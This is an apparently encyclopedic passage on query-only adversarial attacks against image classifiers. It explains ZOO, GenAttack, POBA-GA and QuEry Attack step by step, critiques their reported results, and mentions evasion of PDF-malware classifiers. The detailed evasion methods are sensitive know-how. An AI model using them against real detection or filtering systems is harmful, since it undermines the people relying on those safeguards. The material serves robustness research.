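# Black-box adversarial attacks by genetic algorithms and particle swarms

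## What an attacker with only query access can do

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it. In images, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. The best-known methods for finding such changes need the classifier's internal weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker works without the weights, submitting inputs and using the outputs to choose the next ones. Genetic algorithms and particle swarms are general-purpose search methods that suit this situation because they need only a score for each attempt.

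The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They changed photographs by an average of about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and a leading image classifier of the time labelled the results "ostrich". On images of handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left a classifier right about half the time, while deliberate changes roughly a sixteenth as strong brought accuracy to zero. Adversarial examples therefore lie very close to ordinary images, but random sampling will rarely find one, so an attacker has to search.

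### Classifiers, perturbations and norms

An image is a list x of n pixel values between 0 and 1. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has n = 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A classifier F takes x and returns a probability for each of K classes, and these probabilities add up to 1. F(x, k) is the probability of class k, and the label C(x) is the class with the largest probability. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, also a list of n numbers, and submits x + δ.

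How large is δ? Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three usual measures:

- L0 is the number of values that changed. (For colour images Carlini and Wagner count whole pixels, so a pixel with three altered values counts once.)
- L2 is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).
- L∞ is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.

Take a grey image of only four pixels, x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90), and three ways of changing it.

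| Perturbation δ | Changed image x + δ | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.04, −0.03, 0, 0) | (0.24, 0.47, 0.70, 0.90) | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| (0.03, 0.03, −0.03, 0.03) | (0.23, 0.53, 0.67, 0.93) | 4 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| (0, 0, 0, −0.07) | (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.83) | 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Each of the three rows is the smallest by a different measure. The measures differ much more on a full-size image. Changing every value of a 299 by 299 colour image by 0.05, which is about 13 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, gives an L∞ of 0.05 and an L2 of about 25.9. Carlini and Wagner caution that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly, and a result under one norm is little guide to results under another.

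The attacker's problem is a constrained search. Let ε be the perturbation bound, y the correct label and t a wrong label the attacker chooses.

In a targeted attack, the attacker searches for a perturbation δ that makes the classifier C assign the input x to a chosen class t, so that C(x + δ) = t, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

Untargeted: the same, with C(x + δ) ≠ y in place of C(x + δ) = t.

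In a second common formulation, there is no ε, and the attacker looks for the smallest δ that produces the wrong label. In both formulations, the targeted problem is harder because any solution to it also solves the untargeted one. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack succeeds with any of 999 wrong labels.

The condition on the label is all or nothing, which makes it a bad guide for a search. Attackers who can see probabilities therefore track a margin, which Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, a comparison of 59 black-box attacks, write for the targeted case as

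Δ = (largest F(x + δ, k) over all k ≠ t) − F(x + δ, t).

Suppose a classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.07 for dog and 0.03 for fox, and the attacker wants the label "fox". The margin, which is the highest probability among the other classes minus the probability of fox, is 0.87. If a perturbation shifts the probabilities to 0.86, 0.08 and 0.06, the label is still "cat", but the margin has fallen to 0.80, so the attacker knows the perturbation helps. The attack succeeds once the margin drops below zero.

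### What the gradient is worth

A white-box attacker, who has the classifier's weights, can compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the image, which works much better than trying changes and watching the margin. The gradient is a list of n numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value rises. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the whole list in one backward pass.

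Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is the loss for the correct label. Every pixel value moves by exactly ε, up or down, in whichever direction hurts the classifier. On ImageNet they changed a network's label for a photograph with ε = 0.007.

Their explanation of why such small changes are enough starts from a linear score w·x, with one weight for each of the n pixel values. If the average size of a weight is m and each pixel value can change by at most ε, the sign step changes the score by εmn, which grows with n even though ε stays fixed. With ε = 0.01, m = 0.001 and n = 268,203, the score moves by about 2.7. If each sign is chosen at random instead, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift (if all weights have the same size) is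 only εm√n, or about 0.005, some 500 times smaller. A deep network is not linear, so this is a rough picture, but it explains why random noise fails and shows that the black-box attacker is missing roughly 268,203 signs.

### Two ways round the missing weights

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image built to fool one network also fools another. One option for an attacker is therefore to build or train a surrogate model, use its gradients to create adversarial images, and send those images to the target.

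Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker does not need the target's training data. They began with a small set of images, used the target to label them, and trained a surrogate model on the results. They then shifted each image in the direction that changed the surrogate's output fastest, labelled the new images with the target, and trained the surrogate again. After several rounds, the surrogate's boundaries between classes resembled the target's. A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial examples built using the surrogate.

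Transfer is unreliable, though. When Szegedy and colleagues tested adversarial examples made for one small digit classifier on others, the error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of models. Attackers do better when they build examples against several surrogates at once. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) cites success rates of up to 100% for this approach in some settings.

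The other way is to query the target itself and use its answers to guide the search, as genetic algorithms and particle swarms do. In a score-based attack the attacker sees the class probabilities, while in a label-only attack they see just the winning label. Brendel and colleagues argue that label-only attacks, which they call decision-based, are the realistic case because deployed systems rarely reveal their scores. Label-only attacks are also much harder. In the cat and fox example, the attacker gets "cat" both times and learns nothing about whether the perturbation helped.

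The Boundary Attack needs only the model's predicted label. It starts from an image that already has the wrong label, such as a real photograph of the target class, and takes small random steps towards the original image, keeping a step only if the label stays wrong. The attacker measures progress by the distance to the original, whereas a score-based attacker uses the margin between class scores.

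"Black-box" thus covers a range of situations. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, sort them by how detailed the feedback is, whether the attacker can query interactively, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's auxiliary data. Sorting attacks this way led them to stronger baselines, which put some earlier claims of state-of-the-art results in doubt. An attack that sees probabilities has an advantage over one that sees only labels, so comparing their query counts without noting this difference is misleading.

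### ZOO and the price of an estimated gradient

An attacker who can see the model's scores can estimate the gradient by changing each pixel value slightly and measuring how the scores change. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) bases its attack on this method. The name stands for zeroth order optimization, which is optimization from function values alone.

They took a strong white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner and rewrote its objective so that it used only the classifier's output probabilities. ZOO minimizes

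‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ),

where the norm is L2, c is a constant that balances the two terms, and f is the margin computed on the logarithms of the probabilities, with a floor at zero. The logarithm matters because a well-trained network often puts nearly all its probability on one class, and the raw numbers for the others barely move. To estimate the slope at pixel value i, ZOO queries the classifier twice, once with that value raised by h = 0.0001 and once with it lowered by the same amount:

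ĝᵢ = [f(x + δ + h·eᵢ) − f(x + δ − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ is a list of zeros with a single 1 in position i.

An attacker who estimates the gradient with two queries per input value needs 2 × 268,203 = 536,406 queries for one full gradient of a 299 by 299 colour image, and a typical attack takes hundreds of gradient steps. A white-box attacker gets each gradient from one backward pass.

Estimating a full gradient takes too many queries to be practical, so ZOO updates a random batch of 128 values at a time, using 256 queries per batch. It also searches over a coarse perturbation of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values and enlarges the result to full size. For difficult images, it moves to finer grids as the search goes on. Against Inception-v3, a large ImageNet classifier, the untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images within 1,500 batches. This is at most 384,000 queries per image, fewer than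 estimating a single full gradient would have taken. The perturbations were about three times as large in L2 norm as those of the white-box attack, which succeeded every time.

Targeted attacks need far more queries. In one test, the goal was to have an image of a bagel, on which the untargeted attack had failed, labelled "grand piano". The attack first succeeded at batch 15,227, after roughly 3.9 million queries. It failed when the search was confined to one grid size throughout.

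One image is not enough to show how well ZOO works in general, but Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) later ran targeted ZOO on 100 ImageNet images in *GenAttack*. It succeeded on 18%, and the successful attacks took a median of about 2.6 million queries. Three of ZOO's five authors also worked on GenAttack, a genetic algorithm designed to need far fewer queries, so unfamiliarity with ZOO is unlikely to explain its poor results.

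ZOO did well on small images. For targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, Chen and colleagues report a 96.8% success rate. Attacks using a surrogate trained by Papernot's method reached 11.5% at best, even though the surrogate had the same architecture as the target, which should have helped.

ZOO needs so many queries because it estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time. Later methods estimate it using random directions that change every pixel value at once, and need only thousands of queries. Evolutionary attacks went further and did not use the gradient at all.

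### Search by selection

An evolutionary algorithm improves a population of candidate solutions by repeating a loop, which *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes in general form. The algorithm evaluates every candidate with a fitness function, then selects parents, favouring the fitter ones. It makes new candidates from the parents by variation, such as mutation (a small random change to one parent) or recombination (a mixture of two). The old and new candidates then compete for places in the next generation.

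In an attack on an image classifier, each candidate is a perturbation within the bound ε, and its fitness is usually some version of the negated margin, so that higher is better. Evaluating a candidate takes one query, so a population of 50 that runs for 200 generations uses about 10,000 queries, whatever the size of the image. Particle swarms work in broadly the same way, except that the candidates move through the search space instead of producing offspring.

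Selection only requires knowing which candidates scored better, so the fitness function can have flat steps or kinks that would ruin an estimate of its slope. But at least some candidates must score differently. If the attacker sees only labels and the classifier labels every candidate "cat", selection can't rank them, and the attacker has to start from an image that the classifier already mislabels, as the Boundary Attack does.

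The number of queries per generation does not depend on n, but the progress per query does. When a mutation randomly changes 268,203 values, the effects mostly cancel, as they do with random noise. Selection can accumulate the small gains that remain, but it may not do so fast enough. One remedy is to search a smaller space, as ZOO did.

### Before GenAttack

People were evading classifiers before deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates adversarial examples against the linear classifiers in spam filters to 2004. Evolutionary search was first used about a decade later, in an experiment with a different aim.

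Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, tested whether a network would confidently recognize objects in images that mean nothing to people. They used the MAP-Elites algorithm, which stores the image that has received the network's highest confidence so far for each class. At each step it picks a stored image at random, mutates a copy and runs the copy through the network. If the network gives the copy a higher confidence for any class than it gave that class's stored image, the copy replaces that image.

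On handwritten digits, the algorithm took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that looked like static but that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. ImageNet was harder. When the algorithm mutated pixels independently, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached 99%. When it instead evolved small networks that compute a colour from each pixel's position, a single mutation could alter a pattern across the whole image, and the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The target network and the fitness function were the same in both runs, so the gain came from how the algorithm represented an image.

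These "fooling images" are not adversarial examples in the sense defined above, because there is no original image and so no bound on the perturbation. But the evolutionary runs used only the network's scores, which are all a score-based attacker has.

In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) attacked two classifiers that separate malicious PDF documents from harmless ones. Their search varied a malicious document at random and looked for versions that the classifier accepted as benign. *Evading Machine Learning Classifiers* (2015), which announced the work, traces this method to genetic programming. No norm makes sense for measuring changes to such a document, so they instead required each variant to keep its original behaviour. The search found a successful variant of each of the 500 starting documents against both classifiers.

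The first black-box attacks on images were simpler. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) changed one or a few pixels at random and observed the output. They then improved on this method with a greedy local search for the pixels that mattered most. Even these elementary attacks exposed weaknesses in deep networks. They proposed these attacks as a litmus test for anyone designing a robust network.

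## GenAttack and other genetic algorithms

GenAttack is the best-known genetic algorithm for fooling image classifiers. Alzantot and colleagues built it for targeted attacks, in which the attacker sees the class probabilities, wants the classifier to output a particular wrong label t, and may change each pixel value by at most ε (δmax in their notation). It uses a population of only six images and makes each new candidate by mixing two earlier ones and adding random noise.

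### One generation, step by step

The attack starts from N copies of the original image and adds a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value in every copy. It then repeats these steps until it succeeds or runs out of queries:

1. Query the classifier on each candidate. If p is the probability of the target class t, the candidate's fitness is Φ = log p − log(total probability of all other classes).
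2. Find the fittest candidate, called the elite. If its label is t, stop. Otherwise copy it unchanged into the next generation.
3. Give each candidate i the selection probability Pᵢ = exp(Φᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Φⱼ/τ), where τ is a constant called the temperature.
4. For each of the N − 1 places still open, draw two parents at random with these probabilities.
5. Build a child value by value, taking each pixel value from parent 1 with probability q and from parent 2 otherwise. This is the crossover.
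6. Mutate the child: with probability ρ, add to each value a random number between −αε and αε.
7. Clip the child, moving any value that is now more than ε from the original back to the bound.

The probabilities add up to 1, so Φ is log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the target class. It is −4.6 at p = 0.01 and zero at p = 0.5. Alzantot and colleagues chose Φ over p because they also wanted to reward candidates for lowering the other classes' probabilities, and they found it more efficient. But lowering the total of those probabilities is the same as raising p, so Φ and p rank the candidates identically. They differ only in the gaps between fitness values, and selection depends on those gaps.

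Early in a targeted attack, p is tiny. Suppose two candidates have p = 0.001 and p = 0.002. Their log-odds differ by 0.69, so at a temperature of 0.3 the second is ten times as likely to become a parent. If the fitness were p itself, they would differ by only 0.001 and have almost equal chances, so selection would have little effect at the stage when it matters most.

The temperature τ sets how strongly selection favours the best candidates. As τ approaches zero, the fittest candidate is chosen as a parent almost every time, and at a very high τ all six are about equally likely to be chosen. Copying the elite ensures that the best fitness never falls from one generation to the next, provided the classifier always returns the same output for the same image.

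### A case with four pixels

Take a classifier with two classes and an image of four pixels, and suppose that the fitness is linear in the perturbation:

Φ = −0.6 + w·δ, with w = (4, −2, 1, −3) and ε = 0.1.

The attacker does not know w. Two of the candidates in the population, A and B, become parents.

| Candidate | Perturbation δ | w·δ | Φ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | −0.60 | 0.35 |
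| Parent A | (0.08, 0.02, −0.05, 0.04) | 0.11 | −0.49 | 0.38 |
| Parent B | (−0.03, −0.09, 0.06, −0.07) | 0.33 | −0.27 | 0.43 |
| Child | (0.08, −0.09, 0.06, −0.07) | 0.77 | +0.17 | 0.54 |

The classifier gives neither parent the target label. Parent A's first value adds 0.32 to its fitness, but its other three values all lower it. Parent B's first value lowers its fitness by 0.12, while its other three add 0.45. A child that takes its first value from A and the rest from B has a fitness of +0.17, so the classifier gives it the target label.

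Mutation would have been less likely to succeed. With α = 0.4, it can move each value by at most 0.04, so parent B could cross the decision boundary in one mutation only with favorable draws on three of its four values. If a mutation pushed a value past the bound, say from 0.08 to 0.11, clipping would return it to 0.10. The best perturbation within the bound is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), with a fitness of +0.4, and a white-box attacker would find it in one step from the signs of w.

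Crossover works so well here because the fitness is a sum of separate per-pixel contributions, so a value that helps one parent helps the child just as much. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so combining two good parents can produce a worse child.

### The crossover formula and the released code

How large should each parent's share be? Alzantot and colleagues print the probability of taking a value from parent 1 as

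q = Φ₁ / (Φ₁ + Φ₂).

This formula favours the fitter parent when both fitness values are positive, but here both are negative. With A as parent 1, it gives −0.49 / (−0.49 − 0.27) = 0.64, so the child takes nearly two thirds of its values from A, the weaker parent.

As in the example, the printed ratio favours the weaker parent in every crossover between unequal parents, because no fitness is positive while the search is running. A candidate with positive fitness has p above one half, which makes t the winning label and ends the attack.

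The code that Alzantot and colleagues released does something else. It puts the selection probabilities from step 3 in place of the fitness values:

q = P₁ / (P₁ + P₂) = 1 / (1 + exp((Φ₂ − Φ₁)/τ)).

Selection probabilities are always positive, so the fitter parent supplies more of the child's values. At the code's default temperature of 0.3, parent A supplies 32% of them and parent B 68%. The printed formula is probably a mistake in the write-up.

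An attack implemented from the paper as printed would be slower but would still work, because selection still picks fitter candidates as parents more often and the elite still survives. Two of the 16 possible children of A and B succeed. One is the child in the table, and the other also takes its third value from A and reaches +0.06. Before any mutation, the chance of producing one of these two is 15% with the code's rule, 12.5% if each value is equally likely to come from either parent, and 8% with the printed rule.

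The code departs from the paper in other places too:

- The initial noise changes only a fraction of the values, 10% of them in the recommended ImageNet settings.
- When the mutation rate is adaptive, the code mutates every value for the first ten generations.
- The code checks the whole population for success. With many classes this makes a difference, because a candidate with p = 0.40 fails if another class has 0.45, while one with p = 0.35 succeeds if no other class has more than 0.30.

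Reimplementations can differ further from the original. Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.genetic_attack* (2019) copies the crossover rule from the released code but computes fitness as the target's probability minus the total of the others, without logarithms. Selection is then nearly as likely to pick the candidate with p = 0.001 as the one with p = 0.002. The code also applies the bound ε only to the initial noise, so later mutations can push the perturbation beyond ε. Someone who benchmarks "GenAttack" with this version is testing a different and probably weaker search, under a looser constraint.

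### Coarser noise and shrinking mutations

The algorithm in this form works on ImageNet, but it is expensive. Alzantot and colleagues added two economies.

The first makes the search space smaller. Instead of a perturbation with 268,203 values, each candidate is a coarse one, e, of 96 × 96 × 3 = 27,648 values, which the attack enlarges before every query:

x_adv = x + S(e).

S is bilinear resizing, a standard way to enlarge an image, in which each new pixel is a weighted average of the nearest values on the coarse grid. Averaging values within ε gives a result within ε, so if every value of e is within that limit, the full-size perturbation is too. However, neighbouring pixels have to change together, in patches of roughly three by three. ZOO had already searched on coarse grids, and Alzantot and colleagues took the idea from *AutoZOOM*, a successor to ZOO.

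The second economy makes mutations rarer and smaller when the search stalls. Let k be the number of times that the attack has gone 100 generations in a row without improving its best fitness. Then

ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9ᵏ)

α = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9ᵏ).

At the start, each mutation changes about half of the 27,648 values by up to 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 when ε is 0.05, or about five steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. After ten stalls α reaches its floor, and after sixteen ρ does too. A mutation then changes a tenth of the values by at most 0.0075, or about two steps. Large changes bring quick gains early on, but once a candidate is good, a large random change is far more likely to spoil it than improve it. Alzantot and colleagues found that this schedule needed fewer queries than any of the several fixed mutation rates they tested.

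The released code initially waits longer before it counts a stall. The wait is 300 generations when the target class's probability is at least 0.40 below that of the leading class.

Coarse noise and shrinking mutations together cut the median on ImageNet from 97,493 queries to 11,081, a factor of 8.8. Alzantot and colleagues do not report a run with only one of the two, so how much each contributed is unknown. In an example from the code's instructions, Alzantot needed 74,171 queries without these techniques and 11,696 with them to get a photograph of a squirrel classified as a parking meter.

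### Why only six candidates

A population of six is very small for a genetic algorithm. A larger population explores more of the search space per generation and so needs fewer generations, but each extra candidate adds a query to every generation. Alzantot and colleagues measured the mean number of generations and queries for several population sizes on 20 images, and chose six as a compromise between the two.

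Doubling the population saves queries only if the number of generations needed falls by more than half. Twenty images are a small sample for finding the best population size, which might also differ for another network or a tighter perturbation bound.

### Results on undefended classifiers

Alzantot and colleagues tested GenAttack on MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the target was Inception-v3. They randomly selected correctly classified images and gave each one a random target label. The query budget per image was 100,000 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000,000 for ImageNet. The median query counts cover only successful attacks.

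| Dataset | Images | ε | Success rate | Median queries | Generations of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 0.30 | 100% | 996 | 199 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 | 161 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 | 2,216 |
| ImageNet, without the economies | 100 | 0.05 | 100% | 97,493 | 19,498 |

The last column accounts for the elite, whose fitness the attack already knows from the previous generation, so the first generation takes six queries and each later one takes five. The conversion is less certain for the two sets of small images. The paper gives a population of six, but the commands that Alzantot published for reproducing these experiments use four, which would mean about 332 generations on MNIST and 268 on CIFAR-10. The commands' mutation settings also differ from the paper's.

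These success rates are close to those of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, which succeeded on every image in all three sets. The bound on MNIST is loose, since a change of 0.30 is almost a third of the range from black to white. The bound on the photographs is one sixth as large.

The query count for ImageNet is low given how little the attacker learns from each query. The median attack used 11,081 queries to find a perturbation with 27,648 adjustable values, or less than half a query per value. The attack only needs to get enough of these values right to change the label. Estimating one full gradient by ZOO's method would take 48 times as many queries.

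### Is it 237 times better than ZOO?

Alzantot and colleagues' main claim is that GenAttack needs 2,126 times fewer queries than ZOO on MNIST, 2,568 times fewer on CIFAR-10 and 237 times fewer on ImageNet. Their ImageNet medians, 2,611,456 queries for ZOO and 11,081 for GenAttack, give a ratio of 236, but this discrepancy is trivial and matters less than what the two medians measure.

ZOO's median on ImageNet covers only the 18 images out of 100 on which it succeeded, presumably among the easiest, while GenAttack's covers all 100. In this respect, the ratio of 236 understates GenAttack's advantage. Counting ZOO's 82 failures as attacks that used its whole budget would raise its median to that budget and increase the ratio.

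On the small images the bias is probably the other way, in GenAttack's favor. GenAttack stops as soon as it gets the target label, while ZOO continues after its first success to look for the smallest perturbation that works. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings, ZOO repeats the search up to nine times with different values of the constant c, each time for up to 1,000 batches of 256 queries, so a full run takes 2,304,000 queries. The median that Alzantot and colleagues report for ZOO on CIFAR-10 is 2,064,798, or 90% of a full run, which suggests that many of those queries went to shrinking the perturbation. The different stopping rules may account for much of the factor of 2,568.

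ZOO was also a weak baseline by the time GenAttack appeared. Two other groups had just published attacks that estimate the gradient from random directions instead of one coordinate at a time, as ZOO does.

Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, replaced ZOO's estimate with

g = b · [f(x + βu) − f(x)] / β · u,

where f is the quantity the attacker wants to reduce, u is a random direction of length 1, β is a small step and b is a scaling factor. The formula measures how fast f changes along u and treats that as the whole gradient. It takes two queries, whatever the size of the image. The estimate is very rough: when the attacker uses only a few directions, the theoretical limit on its error is larger than the gradient itself. Averaging over more directions would help, but each one costs another query. AutoZOOM therefore uses a single direction per step until the attack first succeeds,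 and averages over several only afterwards, when it is reducing the perturbation.

AutoZOOM also searches a smaller space. It enlarges a coarse perturbation either by bilinear resizing or with part of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. The attacker trains the autoencoder in advance on unlabelled images, without querying the target model. Tu and colleagues report at least 93% fewer queries on average than ZOO.

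The other attack is by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. It estimates the gradient by averaging over many random directions, then moves every pixel value by a fixed step according to the sign of the estimate. Their experiment closely matches GenAttack's, with the same network, the same bound of 0.05, random target labels and a budget of a million queries, but it covers 1,000 images instead of 100.

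| Attack on Inception-v3 | Median queries | Source of the figure | GenAttack's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack | 11,081 | Alzantot and colleagues | – |
| Ilyas and colleagues | 11,550 | Ilyas and colleagues | 4% |
| AutoZOOM | 13,099 | Alzantot and colleagues | 15% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | 14,737 | Alzantot and colleagues | 25% |
| ZOO | 2,611,456 | Alzantot and colleagues | 99.6% |

Alzantot and colleagues claim that GenAttack needs 25% fewer queries than the attack by Ilyas and colleagues, for which they use a figure of 14,737. Ilyas and colleagues themselves report 11,550, with a success rate of 99.2%. Compared with that figure, GenAttack needs only 4% fewer queries, a difference too small to mean much when one median comes from 100 images and the other from a different set of 1,000.

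GenAttack's lead over AutoZOOM is hard to interpret because the two attacks work under different constraints. AutoZOOM penalizes the Euclidean length of the perturbation but does not limit the change to any single value. At its first success, its largest change was 0.75, fifteen times GenAttack's bound, and its L2 distance per pixel was about three and a half times GenAttack's. AutoZOOM can reduce both afterwards with more queries. Under GenAttack's bound, it would presumably have needed more than 13,099 queries.

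By the measure that makes GenAttack 236 times better than ZOO, AutoZOOM is 199 times better and the attack by Ilyas and colleagues is 226 times better. Nearly all of GenAttack's improvement over ZOO therefore comes from abandoning ZOO's coordinate-by-coordinate estimate, which an attacker can do without a genetic algorithm.

The gradient-estimation attack by Ilyas and colleagues searched the full space of 268,203 values. In that space, GenAttack without coarse noise and shrinking mutations needed 97,493 queries, more than eight times as many. The plain genetic algorithm was therefore much less efficient than gradient estimation on large images, and matched it only with those two additions. Coarse noise isn't specific to genetic algorithms, and Tu and colleagues suggest that it would also improve the attack by Ilyas and colleagues.

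### POBA-GA: shrinking the perturbation after success

GenAttack treats all perturbations within the bound as equally good. Chen, Su and colleagues (2019), in *POBA-GA*, wanted small ones, and wrote the size of the perturbation into the fitness. Their attack is mainly untargeted. While a candidate still has the correct label, its fitness is

Φ = (probability of the runner-up class) − (probability of the correct class),

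and once the label is wrong it becomes

Φ = (probability of the winning class) − (probability of the correct class) − α · Z(δ)/Z_max.

Z measures the size of the perturbation, Z_max is the largest Z in the population when the attack first succeeds, and α (not GenAttack's mutation range) sets the weight given to size. Ignoring size until the first success saves queries, because a size penalty before then would pull candidates back towards the original image.

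Z, their own measure, passes each pixel's change through an S-shaped curve, so that very small changes count for little and the measure levels off for very large ones. They argue that this is closer to how people see noise. In a test on VGG19, an ImageNet classifier, they ran the attack for 5,000 queries once with Z and once with L2. The perturbations from the run with Z were about 25% smaller, even when measured by L2, at the same success rate of 96%.

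The operators also differ from GenAttack's. The initial candidates vary in the strength of their noise and in the number and size of the noisy spots. A random mask divides the values of each pair of parents between two complementary children, so every value survives in one child or the other. The best N of the parents and children form the next generation. Mutation multiplies a few values of the perturbation by factors between 0 and 2, which cannot flip a sign or change a zero. Any direction of change that the search uses at a given pixel must therefore be present in the initial population, which helps to explain why Chen, Su and colleagues put so much care into varying it.

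Their selection formula has the same flaw as GenAttack's printed crossover. It divides each candidate's fitness by the sum of all the fitness values, which are all negative before the first success. Two candidates with fitness −0.9 and −0.1 would get selection probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which favours the worse one. Their worked example has only positive values, so the problem does not appear there. The attack can still make progress because the best N of parents and children always survive.

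The results below are for 250 ImageNet images, with 50 children per generation. Chen, Su and colleagues report averages, while Alzantot and colleagues report medians.

| Target network | POBA-GA success | Queries to first success | AutoZOOM success | Queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 96% | 536 | 100% | 1,686 |
| ResNet-50 | 98% | 492 | 100% | 1,695 |
| Inception-v3 | 95% | 471 | 100% | 1,701 |

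POBA-GA reached its first success more than three times as fast as AutoZOOM, and its final perturbations were smaller, with about a third of AutoZOOM's per-pixel L2 distance on Inception-v3. However, AutoZOOM never failed, while POBA-GA failed on 2% to 5% of images, and if the averages exclude failed attacks, its averages leave out these hardest images. On CIFAR-10, POBA-GA needed 78 queries to reach its first success, only slightly fewer than AutoZOOM's 86, and its full run took 381 queries compared with AutoZOOM's 103.

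These counts are far below GenAttack's 11,081, mostly because any wrong label counts as a success. When Chen, Su and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 50 images, the success rate dropped to between 80% and 84%.

They also tried the attack with labels alone. To replace the missing probabilities, they queried 100 noisy copies of each candidate and counted how often each label was returned. The success rate on VGG19 fell from 98% in the runs with probabilities to 73%, and the average number of queries to first success rose from 536 to 6,276. With 50 candidates at 100 queries each, one generation takes 5,000 queries, so the typical success came in the first or second generation. Selection had hardly begun by then, so the initial noise must have been mostly responsible for these successes.

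### QuEry Attack: stripes and squares

The initial noise has an even larger part in Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*. Their QuEry Attack is untargeted and works under an L∞ bound. Its fitness, which the attack tries to make as low as possible, is

Φ = z_y − (largest z_k over all k ≠ y) + λ‖δ‖₂,

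where z_k is the classifier's raw score for class k before it converts the scores to probabilities, y is the correct label, and λ = 1. The difference between two raw scores equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, so an attacker who sees exact probabilities can compute it as well. Lapid and colleagues added the last term because most of their adversarial examples lay at the edge of the allowed range and they wanted to favour ones nearer to the original.

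QuEry Attack differs from GenAttack mainly in its noise. GenAttack changes values independently, while QuEry Attack uses shapes to which convolutional networks are especially sensitive. Every initial candidate is the original image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which shifts a colour channel by +ε or −ε. A mutation picks a square at random and shifts each colour channel inside it by +2ε or −2ε, and clipping then leaves every value in the square exactly at the bound. The first squares cover a tenth of the image, about 95 by 95 pixels on a 299 by 299 image, and their area halves at fixed query counts. Like GenAttack's shrinking mutations, this moves the search from large changes to fine ones, but the schedule depends on the number of queries rather than on whether the search has stalled.

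For crossover, QuEry Attack flattens each parent's pixels into one row, picks two positions and swaps everything between them. Neighbouring pixels mostly stay together, so a good square has a fair chance of reaching the child intact, whereas GenAttack's value-by-value crossover would break it up.

Lapid and colleagues also rejected fitness-proportionate selection, which they note has fallen out of favour because of known problems. They use tournament selection instead, in which the attack draws 25 of the 70 candidates at random and the best becomes a parent. Only the order of the candidates matters, so negative fitness values and the scale of the fitness cause no problems, and there is no temperature to set.

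The stripes and the squares come from Square Attack, a random search that keeps a single candidate and has no population or crossover, so it is a natural baseline. Lapid and colleagues ran both attacks on 200 ImageNet images per network.

| Target network | ε | QuEry Attack: success, median queries | Square Attack: success, median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 24/255 | 100%, 1 | 100%, 5 |
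| Inception-v3 | 12/255 | 100%, 22 | 95.5%, 32 |
| Inception-v3 | 6/255 | 99.5%, 276 | 99.0%, 263 |
| ResNet-50 | 6/255 | 100%, 211 | 99.0%, 248 |
| VGG-16 | 6/255 | 100%, 77 | 100%, 86 |

A median of one query means that, for at least half of the images, the first striped candidate was misclassified before any evolution had taken place. Even at 12/255, which is close to GenAttack's bound of 0.05, the median of 22 queries falls within the first population of 70. Lapid and colleagues recognize this and call the striped start highly potent.

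Evolution plays a substantial role only at the tightest bound, where the median attack on Inception-v3 lasted about four generations. At that bound, QuEry Attack needed 5% more queries than Square Attack on Inception-v3, 15% fewer on ResNet-50 and 10% fewer on VGG-16. The differences on CIFAR-10 were larger but mixed. Against ResNet-50 at 6/255, QuEry Attack succeeded on 99% of images with a median of 565 queries, and Square Attack on 87% with a median of 449. Against Inception-v3, Square Attack succeeded more often, on 95.5% of images compared with 91%, but needed nearly twice as many queries.

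## Particle swarm attacks

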